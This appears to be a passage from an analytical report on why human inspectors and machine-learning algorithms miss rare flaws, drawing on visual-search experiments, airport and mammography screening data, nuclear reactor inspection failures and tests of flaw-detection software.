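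| Prevalence | Misses | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.3% | 2.7% | 3.63 | 0.19 |
| 10% | 19.0% | 0.4% | 3.40 | 0.76 |
| 2% | 33.4% | 0.1% | 3.45 | 1.24 |

Half of the students did the low-prevalence blocks first and half did them last. The order made no significant difference, so the vigilance decrement doesn't explain the effect of low prevalence. The criterion shifted a lot, but sensitivity hardly changed.

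The same pattern holds across the literature. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Rarity shifted the criterion toward "absent" by 1.8 standard deviations on average, and its effect on sensitivity was indistinguishable from zero. The true shift is probably smaller, since small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons came with usable data. Still, it would take a lot of missing data to eliminate an effect of that size.

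More important for inspection, the shift was about one standard deviation larger when the experimenters told people after every trial whether they were right. When targets are rare, most feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Inspectors seldom get feedback, so Caruso and colleagues suspect that laboratory studies overstate the effect for many real searches. In some experiments where people classified items one at a time without feedback, they instead widened a category as its members became rare. An analyst sorting echoes might similarly start calling harmless ones suspicious. But the effect can occur without feedback. In Fleck and Mitroff's 2007 experiment, *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, people received no feedback and still missed 31% of targets at 2% prevalence, compared with 10% at 50% prevalence.

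Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that trained transportation security officers also miss rare targets. The officers searched five sets of bags. Hopkin, in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, reports that threats were scarce in every set except the fourth, where the officers found a larger share of them. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between professionals and novices. The evidence from radiology is more mixed. Fleck and Mitroff cite a study in which prevalence had no significant effect on the accuracy of people reading medical images, but Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, reports that radiologists missed more than twice as many cancers when the test cases were scattered through their ordinary work as when half of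 the cases had cancer.

Few of these experiments go below a prevalence of 1%, because volunteers would have to look at thousands of images to see a handful of targets. A smartphone game called Airport Scanner got around this by recording millions of searches, which *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Unfamiliarity may explain some of that gap, since players have hardly ever seen an ultra-rare item, just as analysts have hardly ever seen an unusual kind of crack. These frequencies are close to the ones in the pre-screening example, where flagging raised prevalence from 0.1% to 0.9%, but a game played for fun is weak evidence that flagging would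 improve detection as much at work.

### A stricter criterion and an earlier end to the search

Becoming stricter when targets are rare is not foolish. For someone who wants to make as few errors as possible, and minds a miss no more than a false alarm, the best criterion is

c = ln[(1 − p) / p] / d′

where p is the prevalence. With the values of d′ in Miyazaki's experiment, this gives 0 at 50% prevalence, 0.65 at 10% and 1.13 at 2%. The students' actual criteria were 0.19, 0.76 and 1.24. They were a little too reluctant to report a tool at every prevalence, but they adjusted to rarity almost exactly as the formula recommends. (The screen showed them "Correct" or "Wrong" after each answer, which treats the two kinds of error alike.)

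In safety inspection, misses and false alarms are not equally serious. For an analyst with a d′ of 2.49 and a defect prevalence of 0.1%, the formula that weights them equally gives a criterion of 2.78. At that criterion, she would make very few errors overall but find only about 6% of the defects.

Caruso and colleagues describe a leading account in which a searcher has both a criterion and a threshold for how long to keep looking before answering "absent." Rarity could affect both. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a 2019 review, reports that as prevalence falls, people look at fewer objects in each image and answer "absent" faster. They will miss some targets because they never looked at them, and changing the criterion would not prevent those misses.

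Giving the same answer over and over is not enough to make people hurry, so haste does not seem to fully explain why they miss rare targets. If repeatedly pressing "absent" made people answer too quickly, repeatedly pressing "present" should do the same. Wolfe and Van Wert tested this with simulated baggage in which 98% of the bags contained a target. Their abstract, quoted in Schneier (2010), *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, reports more false alarms but no speeding of the "present" answers. The criterion therefore shifts with prevalence in both directions.

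Chan and Chan removed the option of quitting early. Their participants watched 35 disks that slowly changed color and pressed a key whenever one turned a particular green, which lasted two seconds. There was no "absent" key, and sessions were fixed at 15 minutes. Participants missed more targets when a session had 10 than when it had 60. In a further experiment, Chan and Chan measured alertness by asking people to detect flashes. Alertness was no different, but rare targets were still harder to catch. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* (2024) also rejects early quitting as the cause of the effect in moving displays. With still images, where the searcher decides when to move on, the eye-movement evidence suggests that early quitting contributes.

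### Slips of the hand

Fleck and Mitroff proposed the less worrying explanation that people may notice the rare target, but only after pressing the usual key. They had 20 people search for tools and let half of them press another key to reverse their previous answer.

| Prevalence | Misses, no correction allowed | Misses before correction | Misses after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
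| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

Before corrections, the second group did about as badly as the first. Corrections cut the gap between 50% and 2% prevalence from 19 points to 6, and 94% of the corrections turned a miss into a hit. Fleck and Mitroff found no significant effect of prevalence on the remaining misses, and concluded that misses of rare targets are mostly errors of action.

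That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. It tested only ten people, with 20 rare targets each, and the misses that remained were still more than twice as common at low prevalence. Miyazaki notes that later studies found only a marginal benefit from correction when the search was hard. This makes sense because people can correct a slip if they saw the hammer, but not if they never found it or mistook it for something else.

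Speed also affects how likely slips are. Answers in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment took less than three seconds on average. They point out that screeners spend three to five seconds on a bag and radiologists 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray, so slips are plausible at a checkpoint and unlikely in radiology. Slips are even less likely when someone spends an hour and a half reading the data from one reactor penetration. A checkpoint could at least let the screener run the belt back, which is easy and would catch the slips that do occur.

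### Remedies tried in the laboratory

Most attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect have failed, and Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Forcing people to wait before answering didn't remove the effect, and neither did showing them which parts of the display they hadn't looked at. Having two people search gave conflicting results. Asking people to pick the object most like a target eliminated the effect, but it also meant they picked an object in every display without a target. When researchers then asked whether that object really was a target, the effect came back.

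*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, of seven manipulations Wolfe and others tried in 2007, only bursts of frequent targets raised detection of rare ones, and that the bursts also raised false alarms. In the method as Miyazaki describes it, people did 40 trials with frequent targets and feedback before each block of 200 trials with rare targets and no feedback. The aim was to carry people's greater readiness to report a target over into the rare block. Hopkin reports that the airport officers' better detection in the fourth set of bags did carry over to the fifth.

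Becker and colleagues found that scattering the extra targets through the session worked as well as presenting them in a burst. In a version that tracked eye movements, hits rose from 68.0% to 75.6% with no significant rise in false alarms, and they infer better discrimination from this pattern. The false-alarm result is weak evidence for that, because if the rate starts at about 1%, a pure criterion shift large enough to produce the extra hits would raise it only to about 1.8%, or roughly one more false alarm per person. The eye movements are more convincing. The share of targets that people never looked at fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, while the number of objects they inspected before answering "absent" stayed the same, so they were looking in better places.

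The extra targets taught people what to look for. When people searched for a T or an O and all of the extra targets were one letter, detection of the other letter didn't improve. Airports already project fictitious threats into real bags to train and monitor screeners. On this evidence, a screener who keeps seeing fictitious guns would get better at finding guns, but not at finding an explosive that looks nothing like one. An inspection team that planted artificial cracks in its data would face the same limit.

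Rest breaks don't eliminate the low-prevalence effect, though they are a natural remedy for the vigilance decrement. Miyazaki prompted people to rest after every 100 trials and Fleck and Mitroff after every 200, and in both experiments people still missed about a third of the rarest targets when they couldn't correct themselves. Neither experiment had a group without breaks, so the breaks may have helped a little. Filming people lowered the miss rate at 2% prevalence from 33.4% to 30.7%, apparently because they became slightly more willing to report a tool.

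Participants in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. The formula for the best criterion suggests that pay-offs in real inspection would have to be very unequal to offset low prevalence. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a neutral criterion is best only if the inspector loses 999 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm.

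## Inspectors measured at work and the flaws they missed

Most of what psychologists know about long watches comes from experiments, in which participants knew that a missed target would hurt nobody. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, counted 608 studies of the vigilance decrement in the medical database Medline, but only four of people doing their jobs. Inspectors seem to perform better in the few measurements from real work than participants do in the laboratory, but much worse in investigations of missed flaws.

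### Airport screeners on longer sessions

European rules let airport screeners examine X-ray images for up to 20 minutes at a stretch before they must take a break or move to another task. According to Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2023), in *Time on task and task load in visual inspection*, this limit probably derives from vigilance experiments and does not come from research on baggage. For 18 weeks, they tested longer sessions on real passengers' bags at an international airport.

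Real weapons turn up too rarely for the researchers to calculate a hit rate, so they relied on threat image projection, in which the X-ray system adds a prerecorded picture of a threat to the image of a randomly chosen bag. The system records whether the screener reports the threat, then shows the screener where it was. The airport therefore has ground truth for those images, but not for the rest.

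Buser and colleagues randomly assigned screeners to two groups and analyzed those who completed at least eight sessions. The 22 in the study group could screen for up to 60 minutes or stop sooner if they felt tired, and their sessions averaged 35 minutes. The 19 controls screened for about 20 minutes per session. Both groups worked in a room away from checkpoint noise. The study group found 85.5% of the projected threats and the controls 85.7%.

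Similar averages could still hide a decline late in a long session. The researchers therefore modeled how the study group's hit rate changed with time and with load, meaning the number of images a screener had examined per minute since she sat down. Their published coefficients imply these hit rates for a typical screener around midday:

| Load | Earlier in the session | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
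| Low | 87% | 88% |
| Average | 87% | 85% |
| High | 87% | 81% |

("Earlier" and "later" are one standard deviation before and after the average time on task. Low and high loads are one standard deviation below and above the average load.)

The changes at low and average load are small enough to be due to chance. At high load, the share of threats the screener missed rose from 13% to 19%. Buser and colleagues cite a similar result from Meuter and Lacherez (2016), who analyzed an airport's records for sessions of up to 30 minutes. When screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, their hit rate dropped from 94% to 92% after 20 minutes and to 87% after 30.

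Only 15% of the images in the 18-week study appeared during high load, so preventing high load would have raised the airport's overall hit rate very little. Differences between screeners explained 5.5 times as much of the variation in hits as time, load, date and hour of the day combined.

At every load, the screeners also spent slightly less time on each image and sent fewer bags for a manual search as a session went on. That resembles the experiment by Ghylin and colleagues, in which screeners grew stricter and searched less. But Buser and colleagues could not confirm a change of criterion, because their data did not show which of the bags sent for a manual search really contained a prohibited item, such as a knife or a bottle of water. Without a false alarm rate, they could not separate criterion from sensitivity.

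The projected threats also changed the task they were used to measure. In the study group, a projected threat appeared about every six minutes, followed by feedback. The screeners sent 11% of all bags for a search, so they often answered "yes". An analyst reviewing miles of clean reactor data is much closer to the rare-target condition of the moving-dots experiment, in which detection fell. The hit rate on stock images is also a poor guide to how well screeners detect threats unlike any in the collection.

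Screeners could stop when they felt tired, so the data from late in the sessions come disproportionately from people who still felt able to continue. Buser and colleagues suggest that airports consider sessions of 30 to 40 minutes, and the results support this if screeners may stop early. Performance could be worse if the full 40 minutes were compulsory.

### Breast-screening readers who set their own pace

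Unlike airports, breast screening services learn about many of the cases their readers missed. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues analyzed decisions by 360 experts on the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England. Screening found 8,761 cancers, and symptoms revealed another 2,046 within three years. The experts chose their own pace and breaks. For each decision, the researchers counted how many women's mammograms the expert had examined since last taking a break of at least 20 minutes.

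| Position since the last break | Women recalled for further tests | Average time per woman |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 4.66% | 73.7 seconds |
| 100th woman | 3.69% | 60.6 seconds |
| 200th woman | 3.24% | 55.1 seconds |

Most recalled women turn out to be healthy, so the drop in recalls meant fewer false alarms. Cancer detection did not change significantly, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues concluded that accuracy rose with time on task. Differences between the women do not explain the pattern, because in one arm of the trial that supplied the data, two experts went through each batch in opposite orders, and both sped up and recalled fewer women as they went.

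"Accuracy" here mostly measures false alarms, since about 99% of the women had no cancer. False alarms fell from 4.7% of healthy women early in the working day to 3.5% after the 90th case. The researchers' signal detection analysis suggests a stricter criterion with no change in d′, which should also mean more missed cancers. If d′ stayed constant, an expert who found 80% of cancers early in the day would find about 76% after the 90th case, missing one in 20 of the cancers she would have found earlier.

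The study was not precise enough to rule this out. For every five additional women, the estimated odds of detecting a cancer were 0.998 times what they had been (95% confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 women, that is a fall of about 8% in the odds, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues contrast their result with a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, in which the number of cancers detected fell by 5% over the first 100 cases while false alarms fell by 19%. The English estimate is a fall of about 4% in cancers detected over the same stretch, so the two studies hardly disagree. In both, experts probably detected slightly fewer cancers in exchange for far fewer false alarms, though only the Norwegian fall in detection was statistically significant.

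Both studies have gaps in their ground truth. The Norwegian study excluded cancers that readers had missed. The English one counted a woman as healthy if her cancer appeared after three years or never reached the registry. Neither study can show how a reader would perform if someone else decided when she could stop.

### Why detection suffers less at work

The direction of change is much the same in the laboratory and at work: people speed up and become slower to report a target. What differs is how many targets they lose. Part of the reason must be that mammograms and baggage images stay on the screen, so a brief lapse costs little. Radar operators look for fleeting signals, and a Royal Air Force report from 1944, which Taylor-Phillips and colleagues cite, described a decline on real watches after 30 minutes for submarines and 45 minutes for aircraft. (The report gave few details of its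 methods, and another study, of 16 radar operators, found no decline.)

Self-pacing probably helps too. The airport screeners examined about seven images a minute at under four seconds each, so they spent less than half their time looking at bags. Hits fell only when the images came faster. This evidence is suggestive, but the loads were not assigned at random, and screeners who hurried through their images raised their own load.

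Expertise is a less convincing explanation. Experienced readers may take in the gist of a mammogram at a glance and so lose less when they cut the search short, but Ghylin and colleagues also tested professionals, and their hit rate fell even though the images stayed on the screen. The four-hour length of their sessions could matter, as could the fact that no aircraft depended on their answers. Free choice of breaks may matter less than expected, since a 2019 experiment with novices, cited by Buser and colleagues, found no difference in performance between scheduled and spontaneous breaks during an hour of screening.

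### Flaws in the reactor recordings

Analysts of ultrasonic data from reactors have missed flaws that other people could see in the same recordings, even though the analysts are qualified specialists and can keep a recording on the screen for as long as they like.

In spring 2012, analysts at the Shearon Harris plant in North Carolina found flaws in four of the penetrations in the reactor's lid but missed one in a fifth, Nozzle 49. A year later, the plant's owner asked the Electric Power Research Institute to review the recordings again in preparation for the next outage. The institute's reviewers found the missed flaw, and the operators shut the reactor down for repairs. The flaw was about a quarter of an inch long and went about a quarter of the way through the wall, but it had not leaked.

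The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent inspectors to find out what had gone wrong. In *Shearon Harris Nuclear Plant* (2013), they report that seven senior examiners agreed the flaw was visible in the 2012 data and that a qualified analyst should have found it. One of the two original analysts had worked 24 days without a day off, and the other 17. Their quarters were cramped and noisy. Neither complained, and they described such conditions as typical of outages at other plants.

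Two qualified people had reviewed all the data, as good practice recommends. But they worked close together, and the vendor's analysts gave inconsistent accounts of whether they had read the data separately, which the contract did not require. The owner investigated and concluded that time pressure or poor oversight was the likely cause and that the working conditions were a possible contributor. A link to long hours is therefore plausible but not established. People also disagree about whether the flaw was easy to see. Sanquist and Harrison (2021) report in *Human Factors of Encoded Ultrasonic Examinations in Nuclear Power Plants* that, according to the root-cause analysis, it was challenging to detect.

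Analysts at the Palisades plant noticed the echo from a crack but took it for a feature of the tube's shape, so tiredness had less to do with their misses. *Human Factors in Nondestructive Examination* (Sanquist, Morrow and colleagues, 2022) lists eight inspections between 2007 and 2018 in which analysts failed to report the crack, before a visual inspection in November 2018 revealed a leak. They misread the echo because it came from the inside of the tube, and their training had concentrated on cracks that start on the outside. They also compared each set of data only with the previous set. A crack that grows a little between inspections looks nearly the same each time, and the growth became obvious only when investigators compared the whole series.

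If the eight inspections had been independent, each with the usual 20% miss rate, the probability of all eight missing the crack would have been 0.2⁸, or about one in 390,000. The crack was presumably harder to see when it was small, but the analysts also inherited earlier interpretations and shared a belief about where cracks occur, which more rest would not have corrected. Their errors were therefore highly correlated, so each additional inspection gave much less protection than it seemed to.

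Cases like these had led the NRC to start a five-year research program in 2016, which Sanquist and colleagues summarize in their 2022 report, NUREG/CR-7295. The researchers reviewed incidents and earlier studies, broke ultrasonic inspection into its tasks, and interviewed 37 examiners. They concluded that a miss seldom has a single cause and that the causes often arise long before anyone looks at an echo. At the North Anna plant, examiners missed five large flaws with probes that probably sent the sound in at 30 degrees instead of the specified 40. At the Ginna plant, staff had misidentified a weld in the inspection list, so the examiners correctly followed the wrong procedure. Pairing an analyst with an algorithm does not correct such mistakes, because both receive the same bad data.

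For the analysis, Sanquist and colleagues recommend independent review, comparison with more than one earlier inspection, a quiet room, schedules that limit fatigue, and reading each data set without interruption. One vendor already has two analysts read all the data without seeing each other's results. These precautions are sensible, but the evidence for them is thin. Only seven specialists gave interviews about recorded data, and Sanquist and Harrison found no published research on how people analyze it, so they drew on findings from radiology. Independent review has the best direct support, because a fresh review found the flaw at Shearon Harris.

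### Too much track for one inspector

On September 25, 2021, an Amtrak passenger train derailed near Joplin, Montana, killing three passengers and injuring 49 people. In *Derailment of Amtrak Passenger Train 7 on BNSF Railway Track* (2023), the National Transportation Safety Board gives the probable cause as a combination of worn rail, vertical movement at a rail joint, unstable ground and misaligned track. It also found that the track inspector's workload had likely prevented him from making a timely inspection of the area on foot. The board criticized BNSF, the railway that owned the track, rather than the inspector. It said the company had not managed the workloads of employees responsible for safety, and called this a shortcoming in its safety culture.

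According to the investigation described in The Independent's *Rail regulators accused of ignoring safety recommendations after shocking number of accidents*, the inspector drove over the site in a maintenance vehicle two days before the derailment and noted some anomalies but did not get out to look more closely. He worked 16 hours that day and covered 127 miles of track. Nobody had reported a walking inspection there for nearly a year.

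High load lowered detection at the airport by a few percentage points, but on the railway it meant the more thorough inspection wasn't done. It is less certain that an inspection on foot two days earlier would have prevented the derailment, because the track was still deteriorating. The board also found that a locomotive with automated monitoring equipment could have identified the problem if it had passed on the day of the derailment.

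### Why investigations give causes but no miss rate

Investigations begin after someone discovers a miss, so they cannot show how often inspectors miss flaws. Shearon Harris comes closest to providing a count, because the vendor and the Electric Power Research Institute both re-read all of the 2012 data and found no further flaws. By their reading, the original analysts had found four of the five flawed nozzles. With only five flaws, the 95% confidence interval for the hit rate runs from about 28% to over 99%. Even this interval overstates what the case can show, because the NRC would not have investigated if the analysts had found all five.

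The same selection makes it hard to judge what caused the misses. The Shearon Harris analysts had gone weeks without a day off, but they said analysts at other plants had too, and most of those analysts presumably had no known misses. If analysts work such schedules in 90% of outages, about 90% of misses will involve tired analysts even if tiredness makes no difference. To measure the effect of tiredness, investigators would also need the schedules and results from outages where nothing went wrong.

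The NRC inspectors saw no general problem with the rules for reviewing data, reasoning that inspectors who followed those rules had found the vast majority of flaws. They gave no count, and service records could not have provided a complete one. A utility could get a better count by having new analysts review a random sample of old recordings, including some from outages that nobody had reason to doubt. That count would still omit any flaw that both groups of analysts missed, unless engineers had planted the flaw or cut the part open to check.

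## Tests on known flaws: how analysts' and algorithms' mistakes differ

Engineers can avoid the gaps in service records by testing people and software on parts with known flaws. Such a test measures the hit rate of each detector, human or software, and its error profile, which is the set of flaws it misses and sound areas it wrongly reports. Two detectors can have the same hit rate but very different error profiles, and pairing detectors helps most when their profiles differ.

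### Three ways for a person to miss a defect

An analyst may never look at a defect (a search error), look at it without noticing anything unusual (a recognition error), or notice it and judge it harmless (a decision error). In all three cases the defect is missing from her report, so researchers need extra information to tell the errors apart.

Eye tracking can identify search errors, which are misses where the person never looked at the target. In the experiment by Becker and colleagues, these made up a little over half of the misses among people who got no extra targets, assuming that nobody reported a target without looking at it. In the remaining misses, people looked at the target but didn't report it.

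Decision errors show up when inspectors report both what they noticed and what they would reject. *Comparative Analysis of Human Operators and Advanced Technologies in the Visual Inspection* (2022), a study of aircraft engine blades, describes an older experiment by Drury and Sinclair that did this with small steel cylinders. In that experiment, 56.8% of the inspectors detected nicks and dents, but 24.8% of those who did accepted the part anyway. Overall, 43.2% missed the defect, 14.1% noticed it but accepted the part, and 42.7% correctly rejected the part. (The blade study gives 42.7% as the share who failed, apparently by mistake.) About three quarters of the failures were failures to notice the defect, which fits Drury's view that people are worse at search than at decision.

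### Eleven teams and one mock-up steam generator

Analysts of reactor data have more time than factory inspectors, and several of them usually read the same recording. The NRC's *Eddy Current Reliability Results from the Steam Generator Mock-up Analysis Round-Robin* (2009) reports how well 11 teams of these analysts did.

A steam generator transfers heat from the reactor's water through the walls of thousands of thin metal tubes. To inspect a tube, technicians pass a coil through it. The coil induces small electric currents in the metal, called eddy currents, and cracks disturb these currents. A bobbin coil scans the whole tube, and a rotating coil scans selected places in more detail. Argonne National Laboratory built a mock-up of 400 tubes containing hundreds of cracks, as well as dents, deposits and imitation support plates that make cracks harder to recognize. In each team, a primary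 and a secondary analyst read the data, and a resolution analyst gave the final answer.

Argonne knew where it had put the cracks, but it estimated most of their depths by running its own algorithm on eddy-current data. It checked the algorithm against 36 cracks that it cut open, and the typical error was about 15% of the wall's thickness. The record of which cracks were found or missed is therefore more reliable than the depths.

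These are the average results for cracks about 60% of the way through the wall, with d′ calculated from the published rates:

| Cracks | Coil | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outer surface, open stretches of tube | Bobbin | 85% | 0.1% | 4.1 |
| Outer surface, at support plates | Bobbin | 70% | 1.7% | 2.6 |
| Inner surface, at support plates, mostly in dents | Bobbin | 95% | 44% | 1.8 |
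| Inner surface, at the tube sheet (the thick plate that holds the tube ends) | Rotating | 75% | 6% | 2.2 |

The teams found the most cracks where they were worst at telling cracks from sound metal. A dent produces a large signal that can hide a crack, so analysts learn to report dents freely and use the rotating coil to rule out those without cracks. The d′ of 1.8 is approximate because the 44% comes from dents alone, while a few of these cracks were elsewhere.

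Detection also depended on the kind of damage. All the teams readily detected areas thinned by chemicals, but smooth mechanical wear at the support plates was harder to detect. Machined notches were easier to find than cracks of the same depth, so the NRC warns that detection curves based on notches are unrealistically high for deep cracks.

All the teams had identical data, so the differences between their results came from interpretation. The best team detected about 80% of cracks that went 60% of the way through the wall at the tube sheet, and the worst team detected about 60%. For inner-surface cracks at support plates, the NRC puts the probability that the gap between the best and worst teams was due to chance at under 0.1%, though some of that gap may reflect how readily each team reported dents. The NRC also considers the gap on open stretches likely to be real, because that probability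 is under 20%. This is weak evidence, since the best and worst teams are the most extreme of the 55 possible pairs among 11 teams.

All 11 teams missed some flaws, including a tube-sheet crack that went 60% of the way through the wall. If each team independently missed 30% of such cracks, all 11 would miss the same one only about once in 560,000 cracks, so the teams' errors must have had a common cause. They also all missed a worn area nearly halfway through the wall, because the bobbin coil hardly registered it. No person or algorithm reading that recording could have done much better. Other misses look more like individual lapses. In results that the NRC shows for nine teams, only one team missed a crack that went 87% of the way through the wall.

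### Correct reports that a colleague dismissed

Because each analyst filed a separate report, the test also shows where a team lost a crack that one of its members had found. The NRC gives the details for three cracks with difficult bobbin-coil signals:

| Depth of crack, as a share of the wall | All three analysts reported it | Resolution analyst reported it, a colleague did not | Resolution analyst did not report it, a colleague did | Nobody reported it |
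|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 4 teams | 1 team | 5 teams | 1 team |
| 67% | 6 teams | 3 teams | 2 teams | 0 teams |
| 99% (very short) | 3 teams | 0 teams | 6 teams | 2 teams |

The final reports included the crack in 17 of 33 cases. In 13 of the other 16, a team member had found it but the resolution analyst overruled them. If the teams had reported a crack whenever any member did, they would have reported it in 30 of the 33 cases.

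For these cracks, decision errors were far more common than failures to notice anything. But the NRC chose the cracks as examples of disagreement, so they overstate how often such errors happen. The NRC suggests limiting the resolution analyst's authority to make the final decision on such signals. That would keep some cracks from being dismissed, but resolution analysts also remove false alarms, and data from three cracked tubes can't show how many more false alarms the teams would have had to accept.

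A second measurement can mislead analysts in the same way. One crack 99% through the wall gave a strong bobbin-coil signal of 4.5 to 8 volts but only about 0.2 volts on the rotating coil, and analysts with the rotating-coil data missed it. The NRC estimated that the tube would have leaked at a pressure well below what tubes must withstand. Such cases were rare among deep cracks. For 17 support-plate cracks that were more than 70% through the wall and had fairly strong bobbin signals, analysts using the rotating coil were right 98% of the time.

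The NRC also suggests why analysts missed flaws. They expect a flaw's signal to look a certain way and may not pursue an odd one, and they may concentrate on a small part of a very long flaw. These explanations are plausible, but the test recorded only the analysts' reports, not what they looked at or thought. The NRC calls fatigue a conjectural explanation because nobody noted when during the day an analyst read each signal.

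### A commercial algorithm on weld mock-ups

*Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Automated Data Analysis* (Elen, Prowant and colleagues, 2025) reports a test at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory of Box, a commercial system from Trueflaw. The researchers ran Box on ultrasonic data from mock-ups of dissimilar metal welds, which join pipes and nozzles made of different metals. Most of the flaws were cracks produced by repeated heating and cooling. The conditions were favorable because the team collected the data by the same procedure used for Box's training data.

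Box found 92.5% of the flaws and missed three, which implies 37 hits out of 40. A false alarm rate is harder to work out. The researchers give a precision of 0.44, meaning that 44% of the system's reports were real flaws, so the 37 hits came with about 47 false alarms. They also give 44% as the "false call probability," but 56% of the reports were false. The figure can't be the share of sound regions that the system flagged either, because the researchers did not count sound regions. It must measure something else or be a mistake.

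The ratio of about five false alarms to four hits is also specific to these mock-ups, which are full of flaws. In a plant, where most welds are sound, a much smaller share of the reports would be real. Analysts would also have more marks to check than the ratio suggests, because the researchers left out repeated marks on the same flaw. In one example, the system made six marks for two flaws, and of the four extra marks, three were repeats and one had no size.

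In mid-2025, the vendor supplied a newer version that found every flaw. Elen, in *Evaluation of Automated Data Analysis Systems for In-Service Inspections*, reports that it also raised more false alarms. Without the newer version's false-alarm count, readers cannot tell whether it is more sensitive or just has a looser criterion.

### Training on one specimen and testing on another

The same presentation by Elen and colleagues includes experiments from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in which the test data differed from the training data. Researchers trained a neural network on ultrasonic images of a steel plate with four saw cuts. Each image was a thin cross-section, so one flaw appeared in dozens of them. In a pipe with both saw cuts and fatigue cracks, the network flagged 262 of 270 flawed images and none of the 327 sound ones. In another specimen, with three fatigue cracks, it flagged none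 of the 128 flawed images. Its accuracy there was still 73%, because it also flagged none of the 352 sound images.

A network trained on saw cuts can recognize at least some cracks. Sun, Ramuhalli and Meyer (2023), in *An Assessment of Machine Learning Applied to Ultrasonic Nondestructive Evaluation*, had already run a similar experiment on the same specimens, in more detail. Their network flagged between 83% and 100% of the images of each fatigue crack in the mixed pipe, about as many as for the saw cuts. In the specimen that caused trouble, it flagged 31% of the flawed images.

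They suggest that the cracks in the difficult specimen were hard to detect because they were small and lay on the far side of the weld from the probe, so the sound had to pass through the weld. Size is an unconvincing explanation, because the three cracks were about as tall as those in the mixed pipe (13%, 43% and 66% of the wall's thickness, compared with 15%, 43% and 64%) and were longer. The network also did worst on the largest crack, flagging 16% of its images, compared with 54% for the smallest. The weld is the more likely cause, but confirming this would require an experiment with the probe on the other side.

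Changes that would seem minor to a person had even larger effects. These results from Sun and colleagues are all for a network trained on the same plate with saw cuts:

| Test data | Flawed images flagged | Sound images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| A second plate with saw cuts | 83% | 5% |
| The second plate, without the usual cropping of the images | 0% | 0% |
| The original plate, with a different type of probe | 35% | 0% |
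| Three other specimens, with a different type of probe | 0% | 0% |
| The original plate, with the probe's beam at a different angle | 0% | 0% |

Adding the second plate's saw cuts to the training set helped the network find flaws in the difficult specimen. It flagged 95% of the flawed images, but also half of the sound ones.

These percentages are for images, and one flagged image is enough to prompt an analyst to look at a crack. At 31%, all three cracks in the difficult specimen had some flagged images, so she might still have examined each of them, whereas at zero nothing would have prompted her to look at any. The 128 misses are also much weaker evidence than misses on 128 separate cracks would be, because they come from only three cracks.

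### Why an algorithm's misses repeat

Once trained, a network of this kind gives the same answer whenever it receives the same image, so running it again won't correct a mistake. It also usually gives similar answers for similar images. If it can't recognize cracks behind a weld, it will miss them in every pipe where the data look the same, at every plant that uses it.

Suppose an analyst and an algorithm get the same score on a general test with a mixture of cracks, because each misses 20% of them. The analyst's misses are random lapses, while the algorithm misses every crack of one kind, which makes up a fifth of the total. At a plant with ten cracks of that kind, the algorithm misses all ten. The analyst finds about eight, and the probability that she misses all ten is about one in 10 million.

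A systematic fault is easier to correct once somebody knows about it. Sun and colleagues trained one network on the three cracks in the difficult specimen and found that it flagged 67% of the flaw-free images from a plate with saw cuts. After they retrained it with saw cuts from another specimen, it flagged 9% of the flaw-free images and still found 89% of the flawed ones. Every plant that installed the new version would get the improvement at once, whereas each analyst has to act on advice to be careful. But retraining can make correct answers wrong, so engineers have to retest the whole system.

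Real analysts' mistakes are not all random. The analysts at Palisades kept misreading the same crack, and all 11 teams in the steam-generator test missed some of the same flaws.

### People and software on the same parts

*Flaw Detection in Ultrasonic Data Using Deep Learning* (Virkkunen and Koskinen, 2019) compared a neural network with inspectors who had earlier read similar data. The researchers began with a scan of a pipe weld that contained three real fatigue cracks, 1.6, 4.0 and 8.6 millimeters deep. They used software from Trueflaw to alter and move the crack signals, making 20,000 training images. They also copied flaw-free sections from one place to another, so that the network could not succeed just by spotting signs of editing.

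The network made no errors on 100 new images, about half of which had cracks. The smallest crack was 0.9 millimeters. The inspectors' a90/95, a cautious estimate of the crack size they find 90% of the time, was between 1 and 2.5 millimeters. Virkkunen and Koskinen call the network's performance superhuman.

The network made no errors, so the experiment doesn't show what kinds of errors it tends to make. It was also tested only on variations of three cracks in one weld. The training and test images came from the same scan, so the test could not show whether the network would recognize a fourth crack, let alone one behind a weld or one scanned with a different probe. Virkkunen and Koskinen themselves say that nobody should use the network as it is for real inspections.

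In *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data*, Bakhtiari, Shack and Elmer (2016) used the steam-generator mock-up for a broader comparison. They ran a screening program already widely used in the industry on the mock-up's bobbin-coil data and compared the program's detection with that of the 11 teams. They adjusted the program's settings repeatedly, partly by region of the tube, to see how detection and false alarms changed. Because they tuned the settings on data from the mock-up, the program would probably do somewhat worse on an unfamiliar steam generator.

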